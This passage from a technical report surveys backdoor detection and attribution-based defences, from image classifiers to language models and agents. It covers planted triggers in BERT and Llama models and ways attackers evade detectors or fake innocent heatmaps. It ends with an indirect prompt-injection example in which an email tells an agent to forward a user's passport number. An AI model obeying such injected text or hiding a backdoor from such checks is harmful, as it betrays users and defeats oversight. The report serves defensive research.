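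Reese and colleagues say the approach is limited because its results depend heavily on the baseline, especially with Integrated Gradients, and because triggers in object detection and image segmentation usually don't produce clear anomalies in the attributions.

Attribution also worked well for detecting backdoored agents in a simple game where they must avoid lava. A team from the research institute SRI International computed derivatives showing how small changes in an agent's observations affected its choice of action and its estimate of how well it was doing. In one example, some of a clean agent's attributions counted against walking into the lava, while a backdoored agent had no such negative attributions, even though the trigger was absent. A classifier trained on these derivatives reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 without any tuning when the organisers randomised the game's layout.

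The same SRI team studied attention in BERT, a language model. In backdoored versions, a trigger word drew the model's attention regardless of the surrounding text, and the team used this pattern to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. In most of its other work on images, the team reconstructed triggers instead of analysing attributions.

### Weights and reconstructed triggers

TrojAI's teams mostly relied on two other approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. One version flattens the parameters into a single list and trains a logistic regression on the most informative ones. Another adds up the final layer's weights for each class, because a class that the model must assign to any image with a trigger tends to acquire unusually large positive weights. Counterfactual attributions in that layer also depend on those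 weights, so weight analysis can provide some of the same evidence without computing attributions.

Trigger inversion is the programme's name for trigger reconstruction. For a suspected target class $k$, a typical version looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(x_i\odot(1-m)+p\odot m,\;k;\;\theta\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards patterns that produce class $k$ on many images, and the second favours small patterns. Each step follows the gradient with respect to the input, which is closely related to a saliency map. But inversion then changes the image and recomputes the gradient, so it can move towards a trigger that isn't in any available image.

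The table lists selected AUCs. The 2020 AUCs for attribution come from Sikka and colleagues, who tested on held-out portions of the public models.

| TrojAI round | Attribution | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, June 2020 | 0.89 | – | 0.91 |
| Traffic signs, August 2020 | 0.75 | – | 0.91 |
| Traffic signs, December 2020 | 0.72 | – | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
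| Traffic signs, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | 0.80 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | – | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Lava game, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lava game, random layout, August 2023 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

SRI, where Sikka and colleagues also worked, later scored 0.88 and 0.91 with trigger inversion on the August and December 2020 rounds. These scores are well above those from counterfactual attributions, although the test models differed.

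Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew. The table supports this for images, except in September 2022, but is less clear for the lava games. The final report lists SRI's perfect scores on those games among its trigger-inversion results, but it describes SRI using the derivative-based method, which doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so attribution may deserve some of the credit.

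Inversion also gives the buyer a pattern to test on new images, although the pattern may be a natural weakness rather than a planted trigger. A classifier trained on weights or attributions gives only a probability.

The search can be slow. In one object-detection round, older inversion methods averaged 50 hours per model, when the limit was ten minutes. A newer method, ODSCAN, narrowed the search and finished in a few hundred seconds. Inversion can also fail when the trigger is complex or several triggers lead to the same class. Some of the programme's researchers built an attack, GRASP, that evaded gradient-based inversion by changing how quickly the model's output varies around the trigger.

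Another problem is that detectors trained on reference models may learn the habits of whoever built those models. Weight analysis did best when all the models had started from the same pretrained network, which let a defender subtract the original weights. On digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, the logistic regression scored 0.54, and 0.87 after the researchers sorted the weights in each layer. The organisers also tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, and several that did well on their own round did poorly on the others. A buyer therefore has little reason to trust an attribution classifier trained on PDF malware detectors to check a traffic-sign network.

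### Clustering the heatmaps of training images

A developer who holds the training data has an advantage over the buyer because that data contains the trigger. TrojAI focused on finished models and left out the search for poisoned data. Research on defences that act before training is also scarce, and such defences made up less than 5% of those that Abad and colleagues reviewed.

In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) trained a network on the suspect data and computed an LRP heatmap for every image in one class. If the class contains poisoned images, the network should be using the trigger to classify those and the sign itself to classify the rest. They split the heatmaps into two groups with k-means, which assigns each heatmap to the group with the nearer average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until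 they stop changing. This resembles SpRAy, but with the number of groups fixed at two.

Two heatmaps that highlight the same sticker in different places would look very different if compared pixel by pixel. Schulth and colleagues therefore used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares how relevance is arranged within each heatmap and ignores shifts and rotations.

In the main test, they put a 3-by-3-pixel sticker on images of German 50 km/h signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h signs. The attack success rate was 100% at every level of poisoning. The table compares their method with activation clustering, which groups the network's hidden activations. All figures are percentages, and the share poisoned is the share of the 80 km/h class that was poisoned.

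| Share poisoned | Activations: poison found | Activations: clean images flagged | Heatmaps: poison found | Heatmaps: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 90.8 | 3.3 | 99.9 | 0 |
| 15 | 99.3 | 27.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 96.2 | 13.8 | 92.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 40.1 | 90.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 46.0 | 0 | 46.1 |

Heatmaps were clearly better at 5%, and both methods failed completely at 2%. The way k-means works probably explains the sudden failure. It chooses the split that most reduces the squared distances to the group averages. Let $p$ be the poisoned share and $D$ the distance between the poisoned and clean averages. Separating the two reduces the average squared distance by $p(1-p)D^2$. Cutting the clean images in half instead reduces it by about $(1-p)\,\tfrac{2}{\pi}s^2$, if they follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ in their widest direction. In ordinary k-means, separating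 the poison is therefore the better split only if, roughly,

$$p>\frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{s^2}{D^2}$$

Below that level, the algorithm does better by splitting the clean images, which fits the 46% of clean images flagged in the last row. A sharper heatmap would increase $D$ and lower the threshold, but an attacker who needs very few images could still stay under it. Casper and colleagues planted each of their backdoors in ImageNet classifiers by poisoning one image in 3,000.

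Heatmap clustering also beat activation clustering on clean-label attacks, though both methods did well. In all these experiments, Schulth and colleagues assumed the defender already knew which class to suspect.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Training-data attribution scores training examples, rather than pixels, by their effect on a prediction. The classic tool is the influence function, which estimates how a prediction would change if one training example were given slightly more weight in training. Koh and Liang brought it from statistics to neural networks in 2017.

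Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters, $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ the loss on training example $z_i$, and $\phi(\theta)$ the quantity to explain, such as the loss on a suspicious prediction. The influence of the example is

$$I(z_i,\phi)=-\nabla_\theta\phi(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i;\theta^*)$$

The derivation of the formula starts at the trained parameters $\theta^*$, where the gradient of the total loss is zero. Giving $z_i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i;\theta^*)$ to this gradient, so the parameters must move to bring it back to zero. They move by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i;\theta^*)$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of $\phi$ gives the approximate change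 in the prediction's loss. A large negative influence means that extra weight on the example would lower that loss, so the example supports the prediction.

For example, suppose a one-parameter model fits the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 5 by minimising half the sum of squared errors. The best value is the mean, 2, and the Hessian is 4. The gradient for the last number is $2-5=-3$, so the formula gives it an influence of $3/4$ on the fitted value. Each of the other numbers has an influence of $-1/4$, so the outlier affects the result most.

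Measuring how much each training example influenced a prediction could expose attacks that heatmaps can't, such as the clean-label attack on the stop sign at one junction. The altered photographs of speed-limit signs in the training set should have an unusually high influence on the wrong prediction.

Deep networks make the calculation difficult. For a model with a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries, and it generally has no inverse, so researchers use approximations that still take a lot of computation. The method is also biased against the examples a defender most wants to find, because a poisoned example that the network has learned almost perfectly can appear to have almost no influence. For the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that class. This is 0.4 for an example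 learned with 60% confidence and 0.001 for one learned with 99.9%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, renormalised influence scores so that a small gradient no longer hides an important training example. They report that this often improved influence estimates by a factor of ten or more. Their framework, FIT, uses the renormalised scores to find an attack's target when the defender has no suspicious prediction to start from. It searches for predictions that depend on a group of exceptionally influential training examples. Knowing the target can help a defender work out the attacker's goal and perhaps their identity.

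### Can trusted examples explain the prediction?

A buyer without the training data can't search it for the examples that caused a prediction. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether examples the buyer trusts can account for the prediction. They make thousands of small changes to the model's parameters and record whether the loss on the input being tested changes along with the losses on the trusted examples. If the model labels a photograph "aeroplane" using the same parameters that detect wings in trusted photographs, changes that impair wing detection should raise the loss on all of them. If the label depends on a trigger, the loss on that photograph should change independently of the others.

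For a new input $x$ with predicted label $\hat y$, the basic score is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_{\theta}\big(\ell(z_i;\theta),\;\ell(x,\hat y;\theta)\big)$$

A low score suggests an anomaly. The covariance used in this correlation approximates an influence function with a slightly altered Hessian, so the method avoids inverting $H$.

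Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor on four datasets. They summarised each result with the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}})+1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success rate and $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version that checks inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, while the best competitor, STRIP, averaged 0.83. Also comparing the test inputs with one another raised the average to 0.97, because inputs with the same trigger tend to react alike.

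With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the rating was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competitor. That is close to the rating for doing nothing, but it may understate how well the defence worked, because even a perfect defence would score 0.7 if the attack worked only 40% of the time. The results with 5% poisoned may overstate performance, because Keenan and colleagues chose the detection thresholds that gave their own method and STRIP the highest ratings, which a defender couldn't do without labelled attacks.

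On backdoored language models, functional attribution had an AUC of at least 0.98. One of these models had been trained to keep its activations looking normal. Detectors based on activations scored between 0.37 and 0.91 on it, while functional attribution scored 1.00. This is good evidence that functional attribution works against attackers who hide from activation-based detectors, but we can infer little from it about an attacker who trains the backdoor to react like the trusted examples.

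Functional attribution needs an input that contains the trigger, so it can't show in advance that a model wasn't poisoned. In principle, a developer could apply it to training examples, but the experiments scored only new inputs.

These checks therefore suit different defenders. A buyer who has only the finished model cannot use heatmap clustering or ordinary influence functions. The attribution and weight classifiers require many other models already known to be clean or poisoned.

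| Check | Data and models needed | Starting point | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual attributions | A few labelled clean images; hundreds of known clean and backdoored models | None | Building the reference models |
| Weight analysis | Known clean and backdoored models, but no images | None | Building the reference models |
| Trigger inversion | A few clean images | None, though a suspected class saves time | A separate search for each possible target |
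| Heatmap clustering | The training set and a model trained on it | A suspicious class | One LRP pass per image, then clustering |
| Influence functions | The training set and the model | A suspicious prediction, or a search over many | Gradients for the training examples and an approximation to $H^{-1}$ |
| Functional attribution | The model and trusted examples (5,000 in the CIFAR-10 tests, though fewer can suffice) | The input to be checked | About 2,000 altered copies of the model, each run on every input |

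## Can the heatmap itself be made reliable against manipulation?

If a defence relies on heatmaps, an attacker can target them as well as the model's predictions. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, sort attacks on explanations by what the attacker can alter. Someone who controls an input can alter it slightly to change the heatmap but not the prediction. Someone who controls training can produce a model that predicts normally but has misleading heatmaps, either on every image or only on those with a trigger. Someone who runs the whole system can report heatmaps from a different model.

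For a defender, the most dangerous case is a wrong prediction with an innocent-looking heatmap. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes backdoors in which the trigger changes the predicted class, but the heatmap either looks as it would have without the trigger or highlights something irrelevant. Noppel and Wressnegger note that such attacks can bypass Februus, a defence that cuts out whatever Grad-CAM highlights.

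A misleading heatmap can also do harm when the prediction is right. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, give the example of a CT scan where the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, so a radiologist might take a biopsy from the wrong place. They add that most published attacks require knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the attribution method. This suggests that the likely attackers are insiders and people with a copy of the model.

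The remedies below can help only if users have enough access to the model to compute the heatmaps themselves instead of relying on the provider. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) studies providers who explain an unfair model with a second, fairer model that makes mostly the same decisions. Baniecki and Biecek report that detecting this in a remote service would take an impractically large number of queries.

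### Directions that the data leave open

Two models can give the same outputs on all realistic inputs and still have very different gradients. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants mainly by gender, with a weight of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. Suppose the bank also records tax, which is always 40% of income. The quantity $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{tax}$ is then zero for every real applicant, so adding 1,000 times that quantity to the score changes no decision. But the weights for gender, income and tax are now

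$$(0.9,\;400.1,\;-1000)$$

Gender still dominates the bank's decisions, although the gradient suggests that they depend almost entirely on money. The two enormous weights cancel for every real applicant.

Images leave far more room for this. Natural photographs occupy only a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines how the output changes along that surface but not in directions that leave it. Anders and colleagues prove that some model agrees with the original everywhere on the surface while its gradient matches almost any chosen heatmap. After rescaling, the mean squared error of the match is at most $d/D$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the surface and $D$ is the number of values in an image. They prove similar results for gradient times input and for LRP with the epsilon rule.

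They also trained such models on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. The heatmaps took the shape of the number 42, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. A single altered model produced misleading heatmaps with all three methods tested: gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. A buyer who tests accuracy and compares several gradient-based heatmaps could therefore find nothing wrong.

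### Sharp bends in the model

A heatmap can also change a great deal between two nearly identical images in an honest model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the basic reason. The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that join up, but the gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the joins. The first small network from earlier in the report, $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, has such a join where $x_1=x_2$:

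| Input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | 2.00 | (2, 0) |
| (1, 1.01) | 2.01 | (1, 1) |

The output barely moves, but $x_2$ goes from irrelevant to as important as $x_1$.

Large networks have a huge number of these joins. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed how far an attacker can exploit them. They made barely visible changes to ImageNet photographs so that each photograph's heatmap closely resembled that of an unrelated picture, for instance giving a dog the heatmap of a cat. This worked for all six attribution methods they tried, including LRP with the positive-only rule, and the predicted class never changed. They attribute the problem to the sharp curvature of the surface on which the output stays constant, because the gradient always points at right angles to that surface.

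### What a robust heatmap would be

Researchers use "robust" for several different properties, which Noppel and Wressnegger separate. Three of them are enough for most purposes. Let $R(x)$ be the heatmap for input $x$, rescaled so that overall brightness doesn't matter.

- **Similar nearby:** if $\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\delta$, then $\lVert R(x)-R(x')\rVert\le\varepsilon$.
- **Similar nearby within a class:** the same limit applies, but only when the model assigns $x$ and $x'$ to the same class.
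- **Bounded rate:** $\lVert R(x)-R(x')\rVert\le K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$ for some constant $K$.

A bounded rate implies similarity nearby. If the distance between the inputs is at most $\delta$, then

$$\lVert R(x)-R(x')\rVert\;\le\;K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;K\delta$$

With $K=2$ and $\delta=0.1$, for example, the heatmap can change by at most 0.2. Any $\varepsilon$ of at least $K\delta$ therefore works. (The inequality is reversed in the paper's lemma but correct in its proof.) The converse fails, because a heatmap that stays within 0.2 could still change by that much in one jump. In the small network, the gradient changes by about 1.41 over a distance of 0.02, which requires a $K$ of 71. Points closer to the join require ever larger values, so no finite $K$ exists.

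The robustness property a defender needs depends on the attacker's goal. Similarity within a class is enough against an attacker who wants to change the heatmap but keep the prediction. If the attacker also changes the prediction, the defender needs similarity across classes, but a detector cannot identify adversarial inputs from a heatmap that must stay the same. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that all their robustness notions help an attacker who wants a wrong prediction with an unchanged heatmap. That seems too strong for similarity within a class, which does not restrict the heatmap once the class changes, although this property does not protect against such an attacker either. Requiring the heatmap to change with the class would help detectors, but would also help an attacker who wants to disrupt both the prediction and the heatmap.

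In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that most robustness measures largely ignore changes in the model's output, so researchers can mistake a weakness in the network for one in the attribution method. If the output has changed, a faithful heatmap may have to change too.

### Smoothing and averaging

Since the joins come from ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues compute the heatmap with a rounded version of it:

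$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta t}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ gives nearly the original ReLU, and a small one gives a gentle curve. They prove that the direction of the gradient then changes at a rate of at most $\beta C$, where $C$ depends on the weights, so lowering $\beta$ lowers the bound. But they measure distance along the surface of constant output, which can be much longer than the straight-line distance between two images, so two photographs that look alike may still have quite different heatmaps.

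In the experiments, a $\beta$ of about 1 largely restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images. An attacker who knew about the smoothing had less success than against unsmoothed heatmaps, but smoothing didn't rule out manipulation. SmoothGrad was about as robust but needs 10 to 50 passes instead of one.

In the small network, smoothing with $\beta=1$ gives a gradient of about $(1.38,\,0.38)$ at both $(1,\,0.99)$ and $(1,\,1.01)$. This removes the jump, but the heatmap matches neither of the true gradients, $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, because it describes a smoother network than the one that made the prediction. Using softplus in the deployed model too would remove that mismatch, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) warns that replacing activation functions can hurt performance.

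Another option is to average several attribution methods. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) suggests that this should help because a manipulation usually exploits local quirks of one method and transfers poorly to others. If an attack changes only one of four heatmaps, the average changes by a quarter as much. In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) found that the average was more robust on ImageNet than any single method, even when the attacker knew the weights and the methods in the mixture.

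These attacks manipulated inputs. Averaging is a weaker safeguard against a manipulated model, as shown by the model that fooled three gradient-based methods at once. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the methods share.

### Training for stable attributions

Developers can also train the model with a penalty on changes in the heatmap, or on the curvature that permits them. Baniecki and Biecek describe several such penalties. One keeps Integrated Gradients stable under perturbation, and a later version also made the predictions more robust to adversarial examples. The main drawback is the added computation, because differentiating a heatmap built from gradients requires second derivatives.

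*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) argues that a robust model is the natural starting point for robust explanations. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) follows this approach by combining adversarial training with a block that blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. This suppresses fine-grained activity inside the network and produces less noisy saliency maps.

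Noppel and Wressnegger point out that a developer who penalises a model for highlighting the background uses much the same technique as an attacker who wants to hide a feature. If the network learns to produce the requested heatmap but still relies on the wrong cue, the developer has in effect manipulated the model unintentionally.

### Removing the undetermined directions

In the bank example, the misleading part of the gradient points along a direction in which no applicant's data can vary. Anders and colleagues remove such components by projecting the heatmap onto the data manifold. After projection, the bank's original and manipulated models both give about $(0.9,\,0.09,\,0.03)$, and gender is dominant again. On images, projection made the heatmaps of honest and manipulated models look much alike. When the team trained a model specifically to defeat projection, the projected heatmaps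 still held up considerably better than ordinary ones.

Finding the manifold is difficult. It took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and Anders and colleagues describe it as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet. Projection may also be poorly suited to security, because a trigger or an adversarial perturbation can take an image off the manifold of ordinary photographs, and projection could then delete the evidence a defender needs.

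Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2022), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, get a similar effect by averaging over models. A Bayesian neural network is a collection of networks whose weights come from a probability distribution over everything compatible with the training data. They compute an LRP heatmap for each sampled network and average the heatmaps. In the bank example, the data are equally compatible with adding or subtracting 1,000 times the zero quantity, and the average of the two sets of weights is

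$$\tfrac12(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)+\tfrac12(0.9,\,-399.9,\,1000)=(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$$

Carbone and colleagues prove that the average gradient in directions off the manifold is zero in the limit of infinite data and infinitely wide networks.

They tested this by attacking 500 images per dataset and measuring how many of the most relevant pixels stayed the same. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, Bayesian heatmaps were considerably more stable than those of ordinary networks under three LRP rules, even when the attack targeted the heatmap directly. They were also more stable than those of adversarially trained networks, so making predictions robust doesn't always make the heatmap stable. In ordinary networks, LRP heatmaps were fragile even where the prediction barely changed.

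The improvement on CIFAR-10 was modest, probably because real data and networks are far from the theorem's conditions. Carbone and colleagues didn't try ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation, and they consider the method unsuitable for large-scale use at present. A buyer also can't apply it to a finished model.

### Certified heatmaps

The experiments above leave open whether a stronger attack would succeed. A certificate rules out every attack within a stated limit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one for individual pixels. They add random noise to an image 100 times, compute a heatmap each time, and record whether each pixel is among the top $K$ per cent. If a large enough majority of the noisy heatmaps agree, they certify the pixel as important or unimportant; otherwise they abstain. With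 noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a required majority $\tau$, the certificate holds for any change to the image of length up to

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Their main settings, $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, give a radius of 0.10 with 99.9% confidence.

This radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph by 4/255, as in the attacks on gradient-penalised networks, moves the image by about 6.1. The certificate covers one sixtieth of that distance. It also applies to the smoothed heatmap, not the original.

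Anani and colleagues compared twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. LRP and RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, offered the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. The other methods that work backwards to the pixels, including Integrated Gradients, produced almost no certifiable pixels.

A stable heatmap can still be uninformative. When the researchers computed the plain gradient and guided backpropagation at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18, they could certify a large share of the pixels. But the heatmaps were nearly constant grid patterns, and they located the right object in a four-picture collage no better than chance. A method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be even more stable, with $K=0$, but its heatmap would contain no information about the model.

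### A certificate for catching the attacker

The *EnsembleSHAP* guarantee for voting ensembles covers the attack that stable heatmaps don't prevent, in which the prediction changes and the attacker wants the altered features to stay inconspicuous. If the input has $d$ features and each vote comes from a random group of them, the score of feature $i$ for the winning class $\hat y$ is

$$R_i=\frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(\text{the group votes for }\hat y\mid i\text{ is in the group}\big)$$

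The scores add up to the winning class's share of the vote.

Suppose a text has 100 words, each group contains 20 of them, and the vote is 60% to 40%. An attacker who alters one word can affect only the 20% of groups that contain it. To tie the vote, the losing class must gain 10 points overall, so its share among those groups must rise by at least 50 points. The altered word appears in about 19% of any other word's groups, so the class's share among all of that word's groups can rise by at most about 19 points. The altered word therefore ends up near the top of the ranking, unless it started far below the other words.

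If the attacker can alter up to $T$ features, the share of them guaranteed to appear among the $e$ highest-scoring features rises with $e$ and falls with $T$.

In tests on IMDb film reviews with a planted backdoor, the five words EnsembleSHAP ranked highest included 89.2% of the trigger words on average, compared with 49.1% for Shapley values. Deleting the top 10% of words from adversarially altered reviews changed the predicted label in 98% of cases, compared with 84.5% for Shapley values. This comparison somewhat favours EnsembleSHAP, because the Shapley values were computed for the base model, as computing them for the ensemble would have taken too long.

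EnsembleSHAP adds only about 0.03 seconds because it reuses votes the ensemble has already collected, but the ensemble needs 1,000 predictions per text in the main experiments and 10,000 for the certificates. The certificate also depends on the vote for the unaltered text. A tester can calculate the certificate for texts known to be clean, but a defender who receives a suspicious text doesn't have the original and so can't work out how many of the top words the attacker must have changed.

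## Do these defences work for language models and agents?

A language model reads text as tokens, so attribution scores go to words or pieces of words instead of pixels. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and a gradient method has to combine the gradients for all those numbers into one score per token. An attacker can't shift a word by 4/255 as they could a pixel, so they have to insert, replace or rearrange words. A backdoor's trigger may be a rare word, a sentence, a writing style or a topic.

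A text classifier still produces one score per class, but a chatbot writes a response token by token, and an agent takes actions such as sending an email. Anyone computing attributions must decide which output to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the probability of the whole response $r$ to a prompt $p$, whose logarithm is a sum over the response's tokens:

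$$\log P(r\mid p)=\sum_t \log P(r_t\mid p,\,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

A prompt token is important if removing its information greatly lowers the probability of the response. This is occlusion applied to a response instead of a class.

### Masking the trigger words

AttDef, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, looks for words with unusually high relevance:

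1. ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words, checks whether any word looks out of place. If none does, the text goes straight to the classifier.
2. Otherwise, a partial form of LRP scores each word's contribution to the predicted class.
3. AttDef masks every word above a threshold and classifies the text again. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without losing more than 2% accuracy on clean texts.

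A defender who also has the poisoned training data can run the same checks on it, collect the words that often score highly for one label, and mask those too.

Li and colleagues tested AttDef on BERT classifiers for short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDb), news articles (AG News) and offensive tweets (OLID). The triggers were one to five inserted words, or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." Almost every attack worked on the undefended classifiers. With access to the training data, AttDef lowered the attack success rate by an average of 80.0 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.9. Without it, AttDef lowered them by 48.3 and 1.7 points, so about half the attacks still succeeded.

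The table compares AttDef with ONION in the second setting. ONION, which uses no attribution, removes one word at a time and measures whether the remaining text becomes more predictable to the language model GPT-2. The figures are percentage-point drops in attack success rate.

| Dataset | AttDef | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.7 | 44.9 |
| OLID | 24.4 | 63.5 |
| AG News | 66.9 | 68.9 |
| IMDb | 51.3 | 0.1 |

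AttDef has the higher average only because ONION fails on IMDb, where removing one word from a long review barely changes how predictable the text is. On the other three datasets, ONION averages 59.1 points and AttDef 47.3. AttDef is about three times as fast as ONION.

AttDef did poorly on OLID partly because each tweet contained three trigger words, which created the same redundancy problem as in the small networks. With only one trigger, its figure rose to 60.7 points, against 69.0 for ONION. The number of triggers explains most of the gap in this experiment, although Li and colleagues mainly blame unreliable scores for rare words, noting that AttDef worked with several triggers on AG News and IMDb. They also used a form of LRP from 2017, and AttnLRP, which has newer rules for attention layers, might locate triggers better.

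X-GRAAD, the method that Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) proposed in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combines gradients with attention, which trigger words tend to attract in backdoored models. The score of token $k$ is

$$s_k=(a_k-1)\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g}$$

Here $a_k$ is the total attention that the token receives, averaged over the network's attention heads. Its average over tokens is 1, because the attention each token gives out sums to 1. The other factor is the length of the gradient for the token's embedding, $g_k$, divided by the average length in that text. A token with $a_k=4$ and a gradient five times as long as the average scores 15.

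If the highest score in a text exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the suspicious token so that the trigger no longer works. The threshold is usually the 95th percentile of scores for clean texts, so the defence alters about one clean text in twenty. For ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, Das and colleagues lowered it to the 65th percentile, which raises the share of clean texts altered to about a third.

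On BERT, X-GRAAD reduced the attack success rate to zero for three kinds of word-based attack on SST-2, IMDb and AG News, while ONION left it between 3% and 18%. X-GRAAD also lowered the rate from 100% to 1.2% for the trigger phrase "the silver quill", because the model relied mainly on one word of the phrase. Results were worse on DeBERTa, a related model. In one test on AG News, 48.5% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 3.9% under ONION.

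The formula also suggests a way to evade the defence. A token that receives less than average attention has a negative score, however large its gradient, and an attacker who trains the model can influence the model's attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a training penalty that concentrates attention on the trigger to strengthen the backdoor. An attacker could presumably use a similar penalty to push attention away from the trigger, though Das and colleagues didn't test this.

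### Backdoors with no word to mask

Li and colleagues say that AttDef works only against fixed, inserted triggers. Other backdoors use a sentence structure or writing style as the trigger, so each word may contribute only a little. Masking enough words to remove the style could also remove the meaning. Masking a topic trigger could do the same, because the relevant words are the subject of the text.

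How an attacker labels the poisoned data can matter more than the kind of trigger. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested four defences that don't use token attribution against rare-word, phrase and style triggers. The poisoned texts had false labels in dirty-label attacks and correct labels in clean-label ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defences BEEAR and CRoW reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6%, but left that of clean-label attacks at about 90%. RepGuard showed the opposite pattern, with average success rates of 91.7% for dirty-label attacks and 30.6% for clean-label ones. Changing the trigger from a rare word to a style usually made much less difference.

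To find out why, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature by multiplying its activation by how strongly it favours the attacker's label over the correct one. They then compared clean and poisoned models on texts with and without the trigger.

In dirty-label attacks, 27 to 35 of the 60 most important features became strongly active only when a poisoned model received a triggered text. One such feature had an average activation of 14.1 in that case and at most 0.5 in the other three combinations of model and text. Clean-label attacks had only 10 to 16 such features and relied more on features that were also active on ordinary text, which a defence can't suppress without risking damage to the model's normal behaviour.

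This is a plausible explanation for the split. Resetting suspicious features to their values in a clean model reduced the attack success rate to 15.4% or less in every test. However, these were the lowest rates Zeng and colleagues could reach with little loss of accuracy, and a defender without triggered examples couldn't identify the best setting this way.

The split may not apply to token scoring. X-GRAAD lowered the success rate of a clean-label attack on BERT from 100% to 1.2%, but the attack's trigger was the rare word "cf", which is easy to locate.

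### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

An attacker can manipulate an agent without tampering with its training. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent retrieves, and the agent follows them as though they came from the user. For example, a user asks for a summary of today's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to a stranger.

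He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test whether the agent would still take an action if the retrieved text had less power to command it. Suppose the agent proposes a tool call $c$, such as sending an email. If $H$ is everything the agent has seen and $\tilde H$ is the same history with the commands in retrieved text weakened, the ideal measure is

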